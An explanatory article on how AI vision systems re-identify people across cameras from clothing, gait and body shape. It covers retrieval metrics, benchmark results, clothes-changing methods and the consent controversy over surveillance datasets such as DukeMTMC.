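# Re-identification of people from gait, clothing and body cues by AI vision systems

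## Recognising people without their faces: cues, terms and measures

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of deciding that two images or videos, usually from different cameras, show the same person. Neither image needs to show a face, and the system need not know the person's name. It compares other cues, such as clothing, bags, hair, body shape and, in video, the way the person walks. Operators use re-ID mainly when the camera can't capture a usable face because it is too far away, its resolution is too low or the person is facing away. Re-ID is often less accurate than face recognition, as Nalty, Peri and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Brief Survey on Person Recognition at a Distance*, because many people share a height, a build and a coat colour.

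### From an unknown figure to a name

A woman in a red coat leaves a shop with her face turned away from the camera over the door. Ten minutes later, a camera at a railway station films her from behind. A month later, a third camera films her in a dark suit. Linking the three recordings takes several separate operations, and an accuracy figure for one is weak evidence of how accurate the others are.

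Detection finds the people in each frame and draws a box around each one. Tracking joins the boxes from frame to frame within one camera's view. This is comparatively easy because the woman moves only a few centimetres between frames, so her position is nearly enough to match her boxes. Once she leaves the camera's view, her position helps little, and re-ID has to rely on her appearance, perhaps with a rough idea of how long the walk to the station takes. *CHIRLA* (2025), a re-ID benchmark, makes the same distinction. Its tracking scores measure whether a system keeps one label on a person through a sequence, and its re-ID scores measure whether the system recognises that person on another camera after a long absence and a change in appearance.

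A working surveillance system needs detection, tracking and retrieval, but most re-ID research deals only with retrieval (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, *Person Re-identification*, 2016). Many experiments start from bounding boxes drawn by hand or supplied by a fixed detector, so their scores leave out some of the errors that a live system makes before matching begins.

In verification, the system compares one recording with one claimed identity and accepts or rejects the claim, as at a gate that checks an employee's walk against the recording stored under her badge number. Identification links an image to a known identity, such as a name or an entry on a watchlist. Biometrics papers often use the word more loosely. In *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), on recognising people by their heartbeat, identification means any comparison of one sample with a whole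 collection. The search at the railway station would count as identification under that definition, although nobody yet knows who the woman is.

A single link can be enough to name her. If she paid by card at 14:02, the shop's video shows who stood at the till at that time, and the card record leads to a name. If she gets into a car, the number plate leads to the registered keeper, who may be somebody else. One clear view of her face, on any camera along the route, can be searched against named photographs. An online account can also provide the link. Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, discuss services that record body movement to animate an avatar. The provider can link a user's successive recordings through the account, and the movement data might also connect accounts that the user had kept apart.

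The woman's name then attaches to every sighting in the chain, including those from before the payment. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If the match at the station and the match a month later each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, both matches are correct only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, some of the footage filed under her name shows a stranger.

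### What the camera can use, and for how long

| Cue | Roughly how long it lasts | What alters it | What the camera must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and bags | Hours | A change of clothes, a coat taken off, a bag put down | One colour image of most of the body |
| Hair | Weeks | A cut, dye, a hat or hood | A colour image sharp enough to show the head, from any side |
| Body shape | Months to years | Weight change, pregnancy, growth; loose clothing hides it | A full-length view, plus a known camera position for true height |
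| Gait | Potentially years | Injury, load, shoes, walking surface, fatigue, age | Video of at least one full stride with the legs in view |

The spans for clothing, hair and body shape are based more on common experience than on measurement. Researchers mostly use a coarser division. *The Early Bird Identifies the Worm* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025) distinguishes short-term from long-term re-ID. Short-term re-ID takes place within a closed setting such as a train station, where clothing is a useful cue. In long-term re-ID, the identifying information has to come from the face, the body and the gait. The match between the shop and the station is short-term, and the match a month later is long-term.

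Clothing is recognisable even in low-resolution images. *Scalable Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015) introduced Market-1501, a widely used re-ID dataset collected outside a campus supermarket. Its images measure 128 by 64 pixels. A head takes up about an eighth of a standing person's height, so it would be around 16 pixels tall. A red coat is still easy to see at that resolution, but infrared footage doesn't record its colour.

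Gait recognition needs video because the useful unit is the gait cycle, the movements between two successive contacts of the same foot with the ground. It can work without colour and fine detail, and many systems first reduce each frame to a silhouette, a black-and-white outline of the body.

Matovski, Nixon and colleagues (2012) measured how long gait lasts as a cue in *The Effect of Time on Gait Recognition Performance*. They used twelve cameras in an indoor tunnel to film 25 people wearing the same white overalls in sessions up to nine months apart. Recognition was still 95% correct at the longest interval, about five percentage points below the same-day result. Changing clothes reduced accuracy far more than the passage of time did. Earlier work had reported a fall from 78% to 3% after six months and a change of shoes, and Matovski and colleagues argue that such studies attributed to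 time the effects of clothing and other changes. Their sample was small, and the silhouettes in this test kept each person's height and bulk, so body shape accounts for some of the 95%.

Laboratory sensors give still higher figures. Park, Lee and Koo (2021) used motion capture to record the joint angles of 488 people and could tell with 99.71% accuracy whether two walks came from the same person (*Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study*). The review *Perceptual-motor styles* describes two studies that retested walkers months or years later and correctly classified more than 99% of them from the pressure or force of their feet on the ground. This is good evidence that people walk differently from one another and that the differences persist. However, a street camera records a clothed outline from one side and does not measure joint angles or ground forces.

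The walk itself also varies from day to day, and *Trait of Gait* (Isaac, Elias and colleagues, 2019) reviews the causes. An injured person restricts the movement of the painful leg. High heels lengthen the part of each stride when both feet are on the ground. A backpack makes the foot push off harder, and a bag on one shoulder changes how the pelvis rotates. A change of ordinary clothes may alter only the silhouette and not the walk, but this is just as much of a problem for many algorithms.

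A system that receives video may not use movement to recognise people. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, using 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. They trained the same kinds of video model separately on full pictures, silhouettes and stick-figure skeletons. The full-picture models recognised the players well but focused on faces and jerseys, and their accuracy fell sharply when a player's appearance differed between training and test. The silhouette and skeleton models were nearly as accurate and were less affected by the change. Free throws are very different from walking, and the models only had to distinguish between players they had trained on. Still, the result is a reason to check which cues any "gait" or "behaviour" product relies on.

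### How a search runs

To compare two pictures, a re-ID system first turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network produces these lists, and it is trained on labelled images of many people to give similar lists to pictures of the same person. No single number need stand for a trait such as "red coat" or "tall". Each list can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar lists lie close together.

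The query (called the "probe" in biometrics papers) is the image the operator is searching for, and the gallery is the stored collection. In the example, the query is the woman leaving the shop, and the gallery is every figure the station's cameras recorded that afternoon. The system measures how similar the query's embedding is to each embedding in the gallery, then sorts the gallery from most to least similar. The woman does not have to be in the training data, so an operator can search for a stranger from a single picture. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues identify this as the difference between re-identification and ordinary image classification, where every test picture belongs to a category the network has already learned.

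### Measuring the ranked list

Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the top result is a correct match. Rank-20 is the share with a correct match in the first twenty results, a sensible measure when a human reviewer will look through a page of candidates. Both depend only on the rank of the first correct image.

Mean average precision, or mAP, takes account of the rest. Suppose the station gallery holds two pictures of the woman, and the system places them at ranks 1 and 4. At rank 1, one result out of one is correct. At rank 4, two out of four are. The average precision for this query is

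(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

although its rank-1 score is perfect. In general, for *m* correct images at ranks r₁, r₂, … rₘ, the average precision is (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/rₘ) / m, and mAP is the mean of this figure over all queries. Implementations differ a little. The Market-1501 paper defines average precision as the area under a curve of precision against recall (the share of correct images found so far), and joining the points of that curve with straight lines gives 0.71 for the same list.

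Zheng and colleagues proposed mAP for re-ID because each query in Market-1501 has on average 14.8 correct images from other cameras, and a system that finds only the easiest one gets the same rank-1 score as a system that finds them all. One model that Metz and colleagues tested on DeepChange, a dataset in which people change clothes, scored 97.5% at rank-1 but only 42.8% mAP. Rank-1 may be enough for an investigator who wants a single lead, but mAP is more useful for reconstructing a person's whole route.

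These two measures are still the most widely used. The ICPR 2026 competition *TVRID*, on re-identifying people filmed from overhead, scored its entrants on them, and *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes the benchmarks as almost saturated. In their usual form, both measures assume that the person is in the gallery.

### When the person may not be there

A search is closed-set if the person is certain to be in the gallery and open-set if the person may be absent. The difference matters because the system always ranks somebody first, even if the woman took a bus and never went near the station.

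Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that real applications are almost always open-set, while many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches. Their counter-examples are a cruise ship that has enrolled every passenger, and the matching of dental records after an air crash. Elsewhere a system needs a threshold, a similarity score below which it returns nobody, and two error rates describe how well that works:

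- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them, because their score is below the threshold or because they rank too low on the list.

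Raising the threshold lowers FPIR and raises FNIR, so either rate means little without the other. In face recognition tests reported by Grother and colleagues, using good portrait photographs and a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. When the threshold was set so that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned a match, the two most accurate algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were in it. Often the right person still ranked first but scored below the threshold. In a live search, the meaning of these rates also depends on how many people pass the cameras and how rarely the wanted person is among them.

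Re-ID researchers have known about the open-set case for years but have paid it little attention. *Open-set Person Re-identification* (2014) showed that the closed-set score is the score a system gets when it accepts everyone. *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020) gives three likely reasons for the neglect: closed-set tests are convenient and easy to compare, existing methods recognised few people once false alarms had to be rare, and no public dataset was designed for open-set evaluation. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), open-set work has no standard terminology or protocol even for faces. A published rank-1 score for body matching is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on a real camera network.

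### Origins

The idea that people can be recognised by how they move comes from psychology. In the 1970s researchers began showing people point-light displays, in which a few moving dots mark a walker's head and main joints and everything else is dark. Viewers readily see a person walking, and, as Hanisch and colleagues recount, they are better at recognising themselves and their friends than strangers. Movement seems to help both by making the form of the body clearer and by having a pattern particular to the person. Computer scientists took up gait in the 1990s. A 1994 experiment reached up to 83% accuracy on 26 sequences of five people, a sample far too small to show much about performance on large groups. From 2000 to 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme on recognising people at a distance by face and gait.

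Matching across cameras has a separate history, which Zheng and colleagues trace to multi-camera tracking. In 1997 Huang and Russell published a method for predicting how an object seen by one camera would appear in another, using features that included colour, speed and vehicle length. Zajdel, Zivkovic and Kröse, at the University of Amsterdam, introduced the term "person re-identification" in 2005. A year later Gheissari and colleagues matched 44 people across three cameras by visual appearance alone, and re-identification became a separate research problem. For some years engineers chose the features by hand, mostly colour and texture. In 2014 two groups instead trained siamese networks, which process two images with two copies of the same network and estimate whether they show the same person. Deep learning soon became popular in the field.

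## Following a person by clothing across cameras

Same-day searches for a person across cameras rely mostly on clothing. For example, a woman filmed ten minutes apart in a shop and a station could be matched by the red coat she wore in both places. A surveillance system processes every passer-by in the same way, so much of the processing is done before anyone searches for her.

### From video to a list of candidates

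The system crops each frame to the detector's boxes, producing one rectangular image per person. Crowded interiors cause problems even at this stage. *ReidTrack Reid Only Multi Target Multi Camera Tracking* (2023), a paper on following people through supermarkets and warehouses, lists the main difficulties: people hide one another, objects hide most of a body, and some people are only partly in the frame. If a crop contains two shoppers, its embedding mixes features of both.

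A tracker then links the crops of one person into a track. *Fast and Lightweight Online Person Search for Large Scale Surveillance Systems* (2022) uses an enhanced version of SORT, a simple tracker fast enough for live video. SORT uses each person's speed and direction to predict where they will be in the next frame, then matches the new boxes to those predictions. The prediction becomes unreliable when someone spends several seconds behind a pillar, so some later trackers also compare appearance.

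The re-ID network turns the cropped images of a tracked person into one or more embeddings, which the system stores with the camera's location and the time. An embedding of 384 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, so a million take up about 1.5 gigabytes. The system can therefore keep embeddings of everyone it tracks, and an operator can later search for someone who was of no interest when the camera filmed them.

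When the operator selects the woman in the shop's video, the system ranks the stored embeddings by similarity to hers. It can then remove candidates whose timing does not fit the journey. Suppose the station is 800 metres away and she left the shop at 14:05. At one to two metres a second, the walk takes between seven and thirteen minutes, so she should appear between about 14:11 and 14:19. If the station's cameras record 20 people a minute, this window contains 160 people, compared with 6,000 over a five-hour afternoon. The filter would also remove her if she stopped for coffee and arrived after the window.

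Most re-identification (re-ID) benchmarks leave out the time each image was taken, so their scores usually measure appearance alone. A working system with accurate clocks could therefore do better than its score suggests. For *Improving Person Re-Identification with Temporal Constraints* (2021), Dietlmeier, Hu and colleagues collected images from five separate camera views at Dublin airport and kept the time of each one, which no public re-ID image dataset did at that point.

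Finally, a human reviewer looks through the remaining candidates, ideally in the original video. The reviewer may notice a limp or an unusual bag that the network missed. But humans can also confuse two strangers in the same coat, and a crop 64 pixels wide shows little else to compare.

### How the network learns

Engineers usually train a re-ID network on thousands of image crops, each labeled with the identity of the person it shows. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the desired one. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) describes the two losses that supervised methods generally combine.

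The identity classification loss treats every person in the training set as a category. For each crop, the network assigns a probability to each person, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01. The search at the station uses only the embedding, not the probabilities the network calculates from it.

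The triplet loss works on distances between embeddings. It takes three crops: an anchor, another picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. For each triplet the loss is

max(0, d(same) − d(different) + margin)

where d(same) is the distance from the anchor to the other picture of the same person, and d(different) is the distance from the anchor to the stranger. Suppose these distances are 0.8 and 0.9, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.2. The ranking is already correct, since the stranger is further away, but only just. Training continues to pull the two pictures of the same person together and push the stranger away until the gap is at least 0.3, for instance at distances of 0.7 and 1.0. The loss is then zero. The margin leaves some room for the shifts that a new angle or different light will cause.

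The total is the classification loss plus the triplet loss multiplied by a weight, which the engineers choose.

Neither loss formula includes a term for clothing. But if each person in the training set wears the same outfit throughout, coat colour is enough to tell most of them apart, and using it lowers both losses. Training then doesn't distinguish between recognising a person and recognising their coat.

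### Benchmark scores in 2026

Researchers usually test same-clothes matching on two datasets. The scores below come from *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), and the dataset sizes come from Balasubramanian.

| Dataset | Images | People | Cameras | ReID-R (2026), rank-1 / mAP | PASS (older), rank-1 / mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 32,668 | 1,501 | 6 | 96.5% / 92.5% | 96.8% / 93.0% |
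| MSMT17 | 126,441 | 4,101 | 15 | 86.8% / 69.3% | 88.2% / 71.8% |

ReID-R, the new method, compares candidates through written reasoning, but it only reorders the top five results of a conventional re-ID network. It scores slightly lower than the older PASS on both datasets, so there is little sign of recent progress on either.

Some tests have no room left for improvement. The PRCC dataset has one test in which people wear the same clothes throughout and another in which they change them. *MINER* (2026) reports that seven methods reach 100% rank-1 on the same-clothes test. MSMT17 is harder, with more cameras, indoor and outdoor scenes, and changing weather, and mAP is still only around 70%.

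### Why a high score may not carry over to a new site

Market-1501 tests the network on new people, but with the same six cameras as in training, the same backgrounds and much the same light. The search is also closed-set, meaning that everyone searched for appears in the gallery. Zhang and colleagues point out that practical searches usually are not closed-set, although they too report only rank-1 and mAP. The people in Market-1501 also keep the same clothes on. When people change clothes in another dataset, PRCC, ReID-R's rank-1 falls to 46.4%.

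A network can score much lower on footage unlike the data it was trained on. Balasubramanian took a CLIP-ReID network trained on MSMT17 and tested it on eight other datasets. Its mAP was 66% on MSMT17, 51% on Market-1501, 39% on footage from an underground station, and 14% on a dataset from Iran, where people's clothes differ from the Western and East Asian fashions that dominate most re-ID data. A much smaller network, OSNet, scored 84% on Market-1501 and only 3% on MSMT17. The paper is inconsistent about which of these two datasets OSNet was trained on, but the scores strongly suggest Market-1501.

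Engineers can recover part of the loss by adapting a network to the new footage, but two versions of a method in *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) reached only about 70% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 after being trained on other data and then adapted. Huaman, Sumari and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Person Re-Identification Datasets and Approaches for Practical Real-World Implementations*, attribute the drop in new cities to differences in ethnicity, clothing, weather and architecture. The camera's position matters too. *Does Appearance Help?* (2026) studies a mobile robot that tracks nearby pedestrians. Its networks are trained first on Market-1501 and then on street-level footage, because a robot sees people from a different angle than a surveillance camera does.

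A network may also place the embeddings of two pictures close together because they came from the same camera and share a background, colour balance and viewing angle. This effect, called camera bias, can make a stranger filmed by the same camera as the query rank above the right person filmed by another camera.

Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-Identification*, measured camera bias by sorting embeddings into clusters and calculating how much a picture's cluster revealed about its camera, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a perfect grouping by person scores above zero, because people do not pass every camera equally often. TransReID, a network trained on MSMT17, scored 23.6 on that dataset's test pictures, where a perfect grouping would score 19.2. On Market-1501, which it had not seen, it scored 13.6 against 6.4 for a perfect grouping, so the gap grew from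 4.4 points to 7.2. Song and colleagues conclude that camera bias grows on unfamiliar footage in general, but SOLIDER, the most accurate network they tested on MSMT17, stayed within three points of a perfect grouping on every dataset.

A simple correction for camera bias is to adjust the embeddings from each camera separately, subtracting the average of each number in them and dividing by its spread. This helps because a change of camera tends to shift many people's embeddings in a similar direction, much as darkening all the pictures would. On a selection of Market-1501 pictures, the correction raised rank-1 accuracy from 76.0% to 84.1% for a network trained on MSMT17. It needs a reasonable number of pictures from each camera but no identity labels, so an operator could apply it at a new site within days. It did not help networks trained with identity labels on familiar footage, where most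 of their camera bias was already gone.

### The Hamburg study

Re-ID training may provide no benefit for some surveillance tasks, Pranav A and A. Lauscher argue in *Training on Mass Surveillance Datasets Provides No Empirical Benefits*, accepted at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Wrobel (2026) summarises the study for the University of Hamburg in *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets*. The researchers tested the common claim that re-ID datasets are useful for surveillance, using tracking as the task. They compared networks trained on these datasets with a general pretrained encoder, which learns from large and varied image collections and has no special training in matching people.

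Re-ID training brought no improvement across eight network architectures and three pedestrian-tracking benchmarks. Pooling five re-ID datasets into one training set did not change this result.

The researchers also found that clothing colour was far easier to recover from the trained networks' embeddings than identity was, and that different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. Wrobel's summary does not name the benchmarks or give the tracking scores, so it is unclear how small a benefit the tests could have detected.

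A result about tracking may not hold for searches across cameras. A tracker usually has to choose between a few nearby people, and their movement is often enough to tell them apart. Appearance helps mainly when people cross paths or disappear from view. *Simple Cues Lead to a Strong Multi Object Tracker* (2023) combined re-ID features with motion and outperformed the best trackers of its time, without training on any tracking dataset. The Hamburg result suggests that a general encoder's features might have worked as well. But in the railway station search, the system has no continuous movement to follow and may have to compare thousands of people.

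Re-ID training appears to make a very large difference for this kind of search. CLIP is a general encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web, and CLIP-ReID is the same model trained further on re-ID footage. In Balasubramanian's tests on Market-1501, which CLIP-ReID had not been trained on, CLIP scored 0.4% mAP and CLIP-ReID scored 50.6%. SigLIP2, the best general encoder on that dataset, scored 6.0%. These figures come from one author at a company, and CLIP's score is low enough that somebody should repeat the test. But the gap of almost 45 points between CLIP-ReID and SigLIP2 is strong evidence that training on re-ID footage helps retrieval.

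The advantage did not extend to photographs of celebrities, where SigLIP2 scored up to 15.3% and CLIP-ReID 7.9%, probably because SigLIP2's web training had included many of the same people.

A network may also be able to learn to tell people apart without any footage of pedestrians. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) studied search models that police might use to find a particular object in hours of video. These models could single out individuals even when their training data contained no people. Perhaps CLIP is limited more by a lack of training in telling similar things of any kind apart than by a lack of pedestrian images. A direct test would compare one of these search models with a re-ID network on the same gallery.

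The finding about colour carries over to retrieval more easily, because a search across cameras ranks people by the same kind of embedding. It also agrees with *Colors See Colors Ignore* (2025), which found that colour information in re-ID networks corresponds closely to clothing. This can help in a same-day search, since the woman's red coat is a good clue if few other people are wearing red. A man in a black coat on a winter evening is much harder to find, and many more innocent people will appear among the candidates.

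Training a network to ignore clothing does not necessarily make it worse at same-day matching. *MINER* describes a network trained this way that reached 93.8% rank-1 accuracy on a conventional test from the LTCC dataset, compared with 85.0% for the next best method.

### Where the training footage came from

Many of the people in re-ID datasets never agreed to take part. Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints* (2021) traces images in biometric research to campuses, CCTV feeds and social media, material that researchers call "media in the wild". Market-1501 shows people on Tsinghua University's campus in Beijing. DukeMTMC, long one of the most popular re-ID datasets, comes from footage of students recorded in 2014 by eight cameras at Duke University in North Carolina. Its re-ID version contains 36,411 images of 1,404 people.

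DukeMTMC's creators withdrew the dataset in 2019 after criticism that they had filmed people without notice or consent, as *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recounts. By then the data had spread far beyond Duke. The research project Exposing.ai reports in *Munich Security Conference* that it and the *Financial Times* investigated Duke's data and Microsoft's MS Celeb, and traced image datasets from American universities and companies to China's National University of Defense Technology and to surveillance firms including Hikvision and SenseTime.

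In 2020 an ethics panel at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended that no accepted paper use DukeMTMC. The panel doubted that all the students had known about the cameras, and thought students had little power to object to surveillance by their own university. Technical reviewers already supported one re-ID paper that used the dataset. The conference accepted it on condition that its authors remove every DukeMTMC result, state that the dataset was no longer available and should not be used, and repeat their experiments on other data.

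The footage remained in use after its withdrawal. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* describes how easily people can still obtain datasets that their creators have taken down, including DukeMTMC. Balasubramanian's January 2026 comparison includes DukeMTMC among its nine datasets and does not mention the withdrawal.

One defence researchers have given for this kind of collection is that it produces realistic images. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* observes that for creators who want natural images, the subjects' lack of awareness has been "a feature, rather than a bug". This defence has some merit for research on behaviour, since people may act differently when they know a camera is on them. It is weaker for clothing, because a coat looks the same whether or not its wearer knows about the camera.

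The other defence of these datasets is that they are useful. The Hamburg study was designed to test this, and it concludes that nobody should build them, because there is no benefit to set against the lack of consent. In *Resisting Surveillance AI*, a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event in Berlin, Pranav A (2026) goes further and calls on the audience to resist AI surveillance altogether. The evidence supports the claim that the datasets have no benefit for tracking, but Balasubramanian's results count against that claim for retrieval. The objection about consent does not depend on either result. If the footage does make people easier to find across a camera network, the students at Duke helped to build that capability without being asked.

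## Recognising a person after a change of clothes

A re-ID network trained on people who each wore a single outfit relies heavily on clothing. Suppose a camera films a woman in a red coat and, a month later, films her in a dark suit. If the network searches for her using the first image, it will probably rank strangers in red coats above her.

In *SapiensID*, Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested SOLIDER, a network trained on Market-1501, on the PRCC dataset, which shows each person in two outfits. SOLIDER's rank-1 accuracy was 99.5% when people wore the same outfit and 26.9% when they changed. Both tests used the same people, but the pictures in the second outfit also came from a different day and camera.

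Training on people who change clothes solves only part of the problem. *QA-REID* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 55.0% for an ordinary network trained on PRCC itself. PRCC's training set has only 150 people, so a network can still do well in training by learning their 300 outfits and which two belong to each person. Researchers working on clothes-changing re-ID mostly look for ways to block this shortcut.

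### The test sets

PRCC contains 33,698 images of 221 people from three cameras. Two cameras film each person in one outfit, and the third films them in another. The test set has 71 people, so a random guess would be right about 1.4% of the time. Some of the outfit changes are small. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows one person who changes only their top.

LTCC is smaller, with 17,119 images of 152 people, but its clothing varies more. Each person wears about five outfits on average, according to *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026), and some wear as many as 14. Researchers usually report scores from two tests on LTCC. In the clothes-changing test, every correct picture shows the person in a different outfit from the query picture. The general test is much easier because some of the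 correct pictures show the same outfit.

DeepChange contains 178,407 images of 1,121 people from a real surveillance system with 17 outdoor cameras. Despite its name, the original test leaves people in similar clothes in both the query and the gallery. Myers, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range*, therefore rearranged the images so that nobody wore the same outfit in both. Their best network, Swin-BIDDS, scored 50.3% at rank-1 on this version. In *The Early Bird Identifies the Worm*, Metz and colleagues report 94.4% for Swin-BIDDS on DeepChange. The two tests may differ in other ways, but matching outfits probably explain much of the gap. They would also explain why mAP on DeepChange can be so much lower than rank-1, because rank-1 needs only one correct match, which can show familiar clothes, while mAP also depends on finding the person in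 different clothes.

### Masking, swapping and choosing outfits

The most direct remedy is to hide the clothes. Wang and colleagues use a parser, a network that labels each pixel as hair, face, arm, garment and so on, to black out everything except the head and limbs. Their system processes the masked and original images in separate branches, then combines the results. Adding the masked branch raised rank-1 accuracy on PRCC from 55.0% to 58.2%, and better ways of combining and comparing the features raised it to 64.1%.

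Masking all of a person's clothing also removes the outline of the torso, which is useful evidence of build. *MSP-REID* (He and Wan, 2026) instead blacks out a random part of each garment during training, which breaks up colours and patterns but leaves the shoulders and waist partly visible. On its own, partial erasing raised rank-1 accuracy on the PRCC dataset only from 55.2% to 56.7%.

Other methods simulate changes of clothes in the training data. Myers and colleagues describe Clothing-Change Feature Augmentation, which alters a picture's features rather than the picture itself. It searches for shifts that change the apparent outfit as much as possible and the apparent identity as little as possible, then trains the network on the shifted features as well as the originals. Xiao and colleagues list its rank-1 accuracy on the PRCC dataset as 61.2%.

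*MINER*, from October 2026, selects training pictures carefully and does not alter them. Each training batch contains people who look alike, and shows each of them in two very different outfits. The loss pulls together the pictures of each person and pushes the look-alikes apart. On PRCC, choosing both the people and the outfits at random gave a rank-1 accuracy of 67.1%. Choosing only the outfits carefully gave 67.5%, choosing only the look-alikes gave 72.0%, and doing both gave 73.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the network distinguish between similar people rather than from showing it more extreme changes of clothes.

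MINER also calculates how many people to put in a batch. Suppose a batch has *m* people and *n* pictures of each person in each of the two outfits, so 2*mn* pictures in all, and the computer's memory limits this total. More people make it easier to learn what distinguishes one person from another, and more pictures of each person make it easier to learn what stays the same across outfits. MINER minimises

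B/m + W/(2n)

where B measures how much the training signal varies between people and W how much it varies between pictures of one person. For a fixed total, the minimum is at m/n = 2B/W. On PRCC this gives about 5 people with 17 pictures per outfit. On Celeb-reID-light, a set of celebrity photographs in which both people and scenes vary much more, it gives about 21 people with 4. The choice matters moderately: the worst splits tested on PRCC cost about two points of mAP.

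The method needs a label for every outfit and at least two outfits per person. Ordinary surveillance footage has neither, and linking a person's outfits automatically would require a network that can already recognise people reliably after a change of clothes.

### Separating clothing from identity with text

In an embedding, the numbers that represent a coat are hard to tell from those that represent the person wearing it. The two are easier to separate in a written description, so *DIFFER* (Liang and Rawat, 2025) uses descriptions to train a network. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and answers in text, writes several captions for each training picture. One covers lasting traits such as age, sex, height and build, while others cover things that can change, such as clothing and hairstyle. A language model then merges all the descriptions of one person's lasting traits into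 a single text.

A text encoder turns the captions into lists of numbers. The image network learns to produce features from which a small added layer can pick out the right description of lasting traits. A second added layer learns to pick out the clothing description, but training reverses the correction that this layer passes back to the image network, which therefore learns to produce features that reveal less about clothing. On PRCC and LTCC, Liang and Rawat suppress hair in the same way. The captions and added layers are needed only in training, so a search uses pictures alone.

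The captions do not cleanly separate lasting traits from clothing. In Liang and Rawat's example, the description of lasting traits mentions short dark hair and glasses, and the clothing description also mentions the glasses. Adding the method still raised the network's rank-1 accuracy by 3.4 points on PRCC and 3.6 on LTCC.

Suppressing clothing cues can reduce accuracy when the person has not changed clothes. Xiao and colleagues trained one network that takes a short text instruction that labels the clothes "changed" or "unchanged". The wrong instruction reduced mAP from 74.2% to 69.1% on LTCC's same-clothes test, and rank-1 from 67.0% to 61.4% on PRCC's clothes-changing test. An investigator often does not know which instruction is right, so the network also has a neutral setting that omits the word.

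Their experiments also suggest that clothing contains some lasting information. For the clothes-changing case, they compared deleting the clothing part of each person's learned description with averaging it over the person's outfits. Averaging worked better, reaching 67.0% rank-1 accuracy on PRCC, against 64.9% for deletion. Perhaps the average retains information about a person's taste in clothes or the way clothes hang on them. On PRCC, it may also retain information about the trousers that some people never changed.

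### Body shape and web photographs

A person's build should stay the same when they change clothes, so several methods estimate the body in three dimensions. Myers and colleagues describe two of these methods. 3DSL trains its network to reconstruct a 3D body from each picture as an extra task, so the features it learns depend more on shape and less on colour and texture. 3DInvarReID separates the shape of the naked body from pose and from the shape and texture of the clothes, then compares the naked body shapes.

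Reconstructing the body is a sensible idea, but the results are ordinary. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, 3DInvarReID scores 57.2% at rank-1 on PRCC and 40.9% on LTCC, below several methods that don't reconstruct a body. A single picture shows only one side of a clothed person, and many body shapes could fit under a winter coat.

The other approach is to train on a much wider variety of people and outfits. Kim and colleagues collected 94 million web images using the names of 3.8 million celebrities. They kept the pictures whose faces matched others found under the same name, which left 4.4 million images of 217,722 people. Because the images were labelled by face, few showed people from behind. The team partly made up for this by adding existing re-ID datasets, including PRCC, which make up about a tenth of the final 4.9 million images.

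The SapiensID network divides each picture into patches three times, once for the whole image, once for the upper body and once for the head. A small face in a full-length picture therefore gets as many patches as a large face in a portrait. The network gathers features around body points such as the nose, shoulders and knees so that it can compare a seated person with a standing one.

SapiensID reached 72.6% mAP on PRCC's clothes-changing test, while HAP, another network trained on the same web images, reached only 49.4%, so the images alone do not account for SapiensID's result. A 2026 successor, SapiensID 2.0, also learns lasting traits from a vision-language model and uses movement between video frames, according to *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026).

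### Scores in late 2026

The table gives rank-1 accuracy and mAP on tests in which everyone changes clothes. CHIRLA is a benchmark of 22 people filmed in an office over seven months. Its scores come from *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026).

| Test | SapiensID | DIFFER | MINER |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 78.8% / 72.6% | 68.5% / 64.7% | 74.5% / 70.0% |
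| LTCC | 42.4% / 17.8% | 58.2% / 31.6% | 60.2% / 34.4% |
| CHIRLA, long-term | 35.5% / 35.0% | 30.9% / 31.2% | – |

SapiensID has the highest scores on PRCC, although MINER's published comparison with 17 other methods omits SapiensID. MINER leads on LTCC, and a second version of it that starts from DIFFER's network has a slightly higher rank-1 of 60.9%. The best methods therefore rank the wrong person first in about four of ten LTCC searches, even though the right person is always in the gallery. On DeepChange, MINER reaches 66.8% rank-1 and 27.7% mAP.

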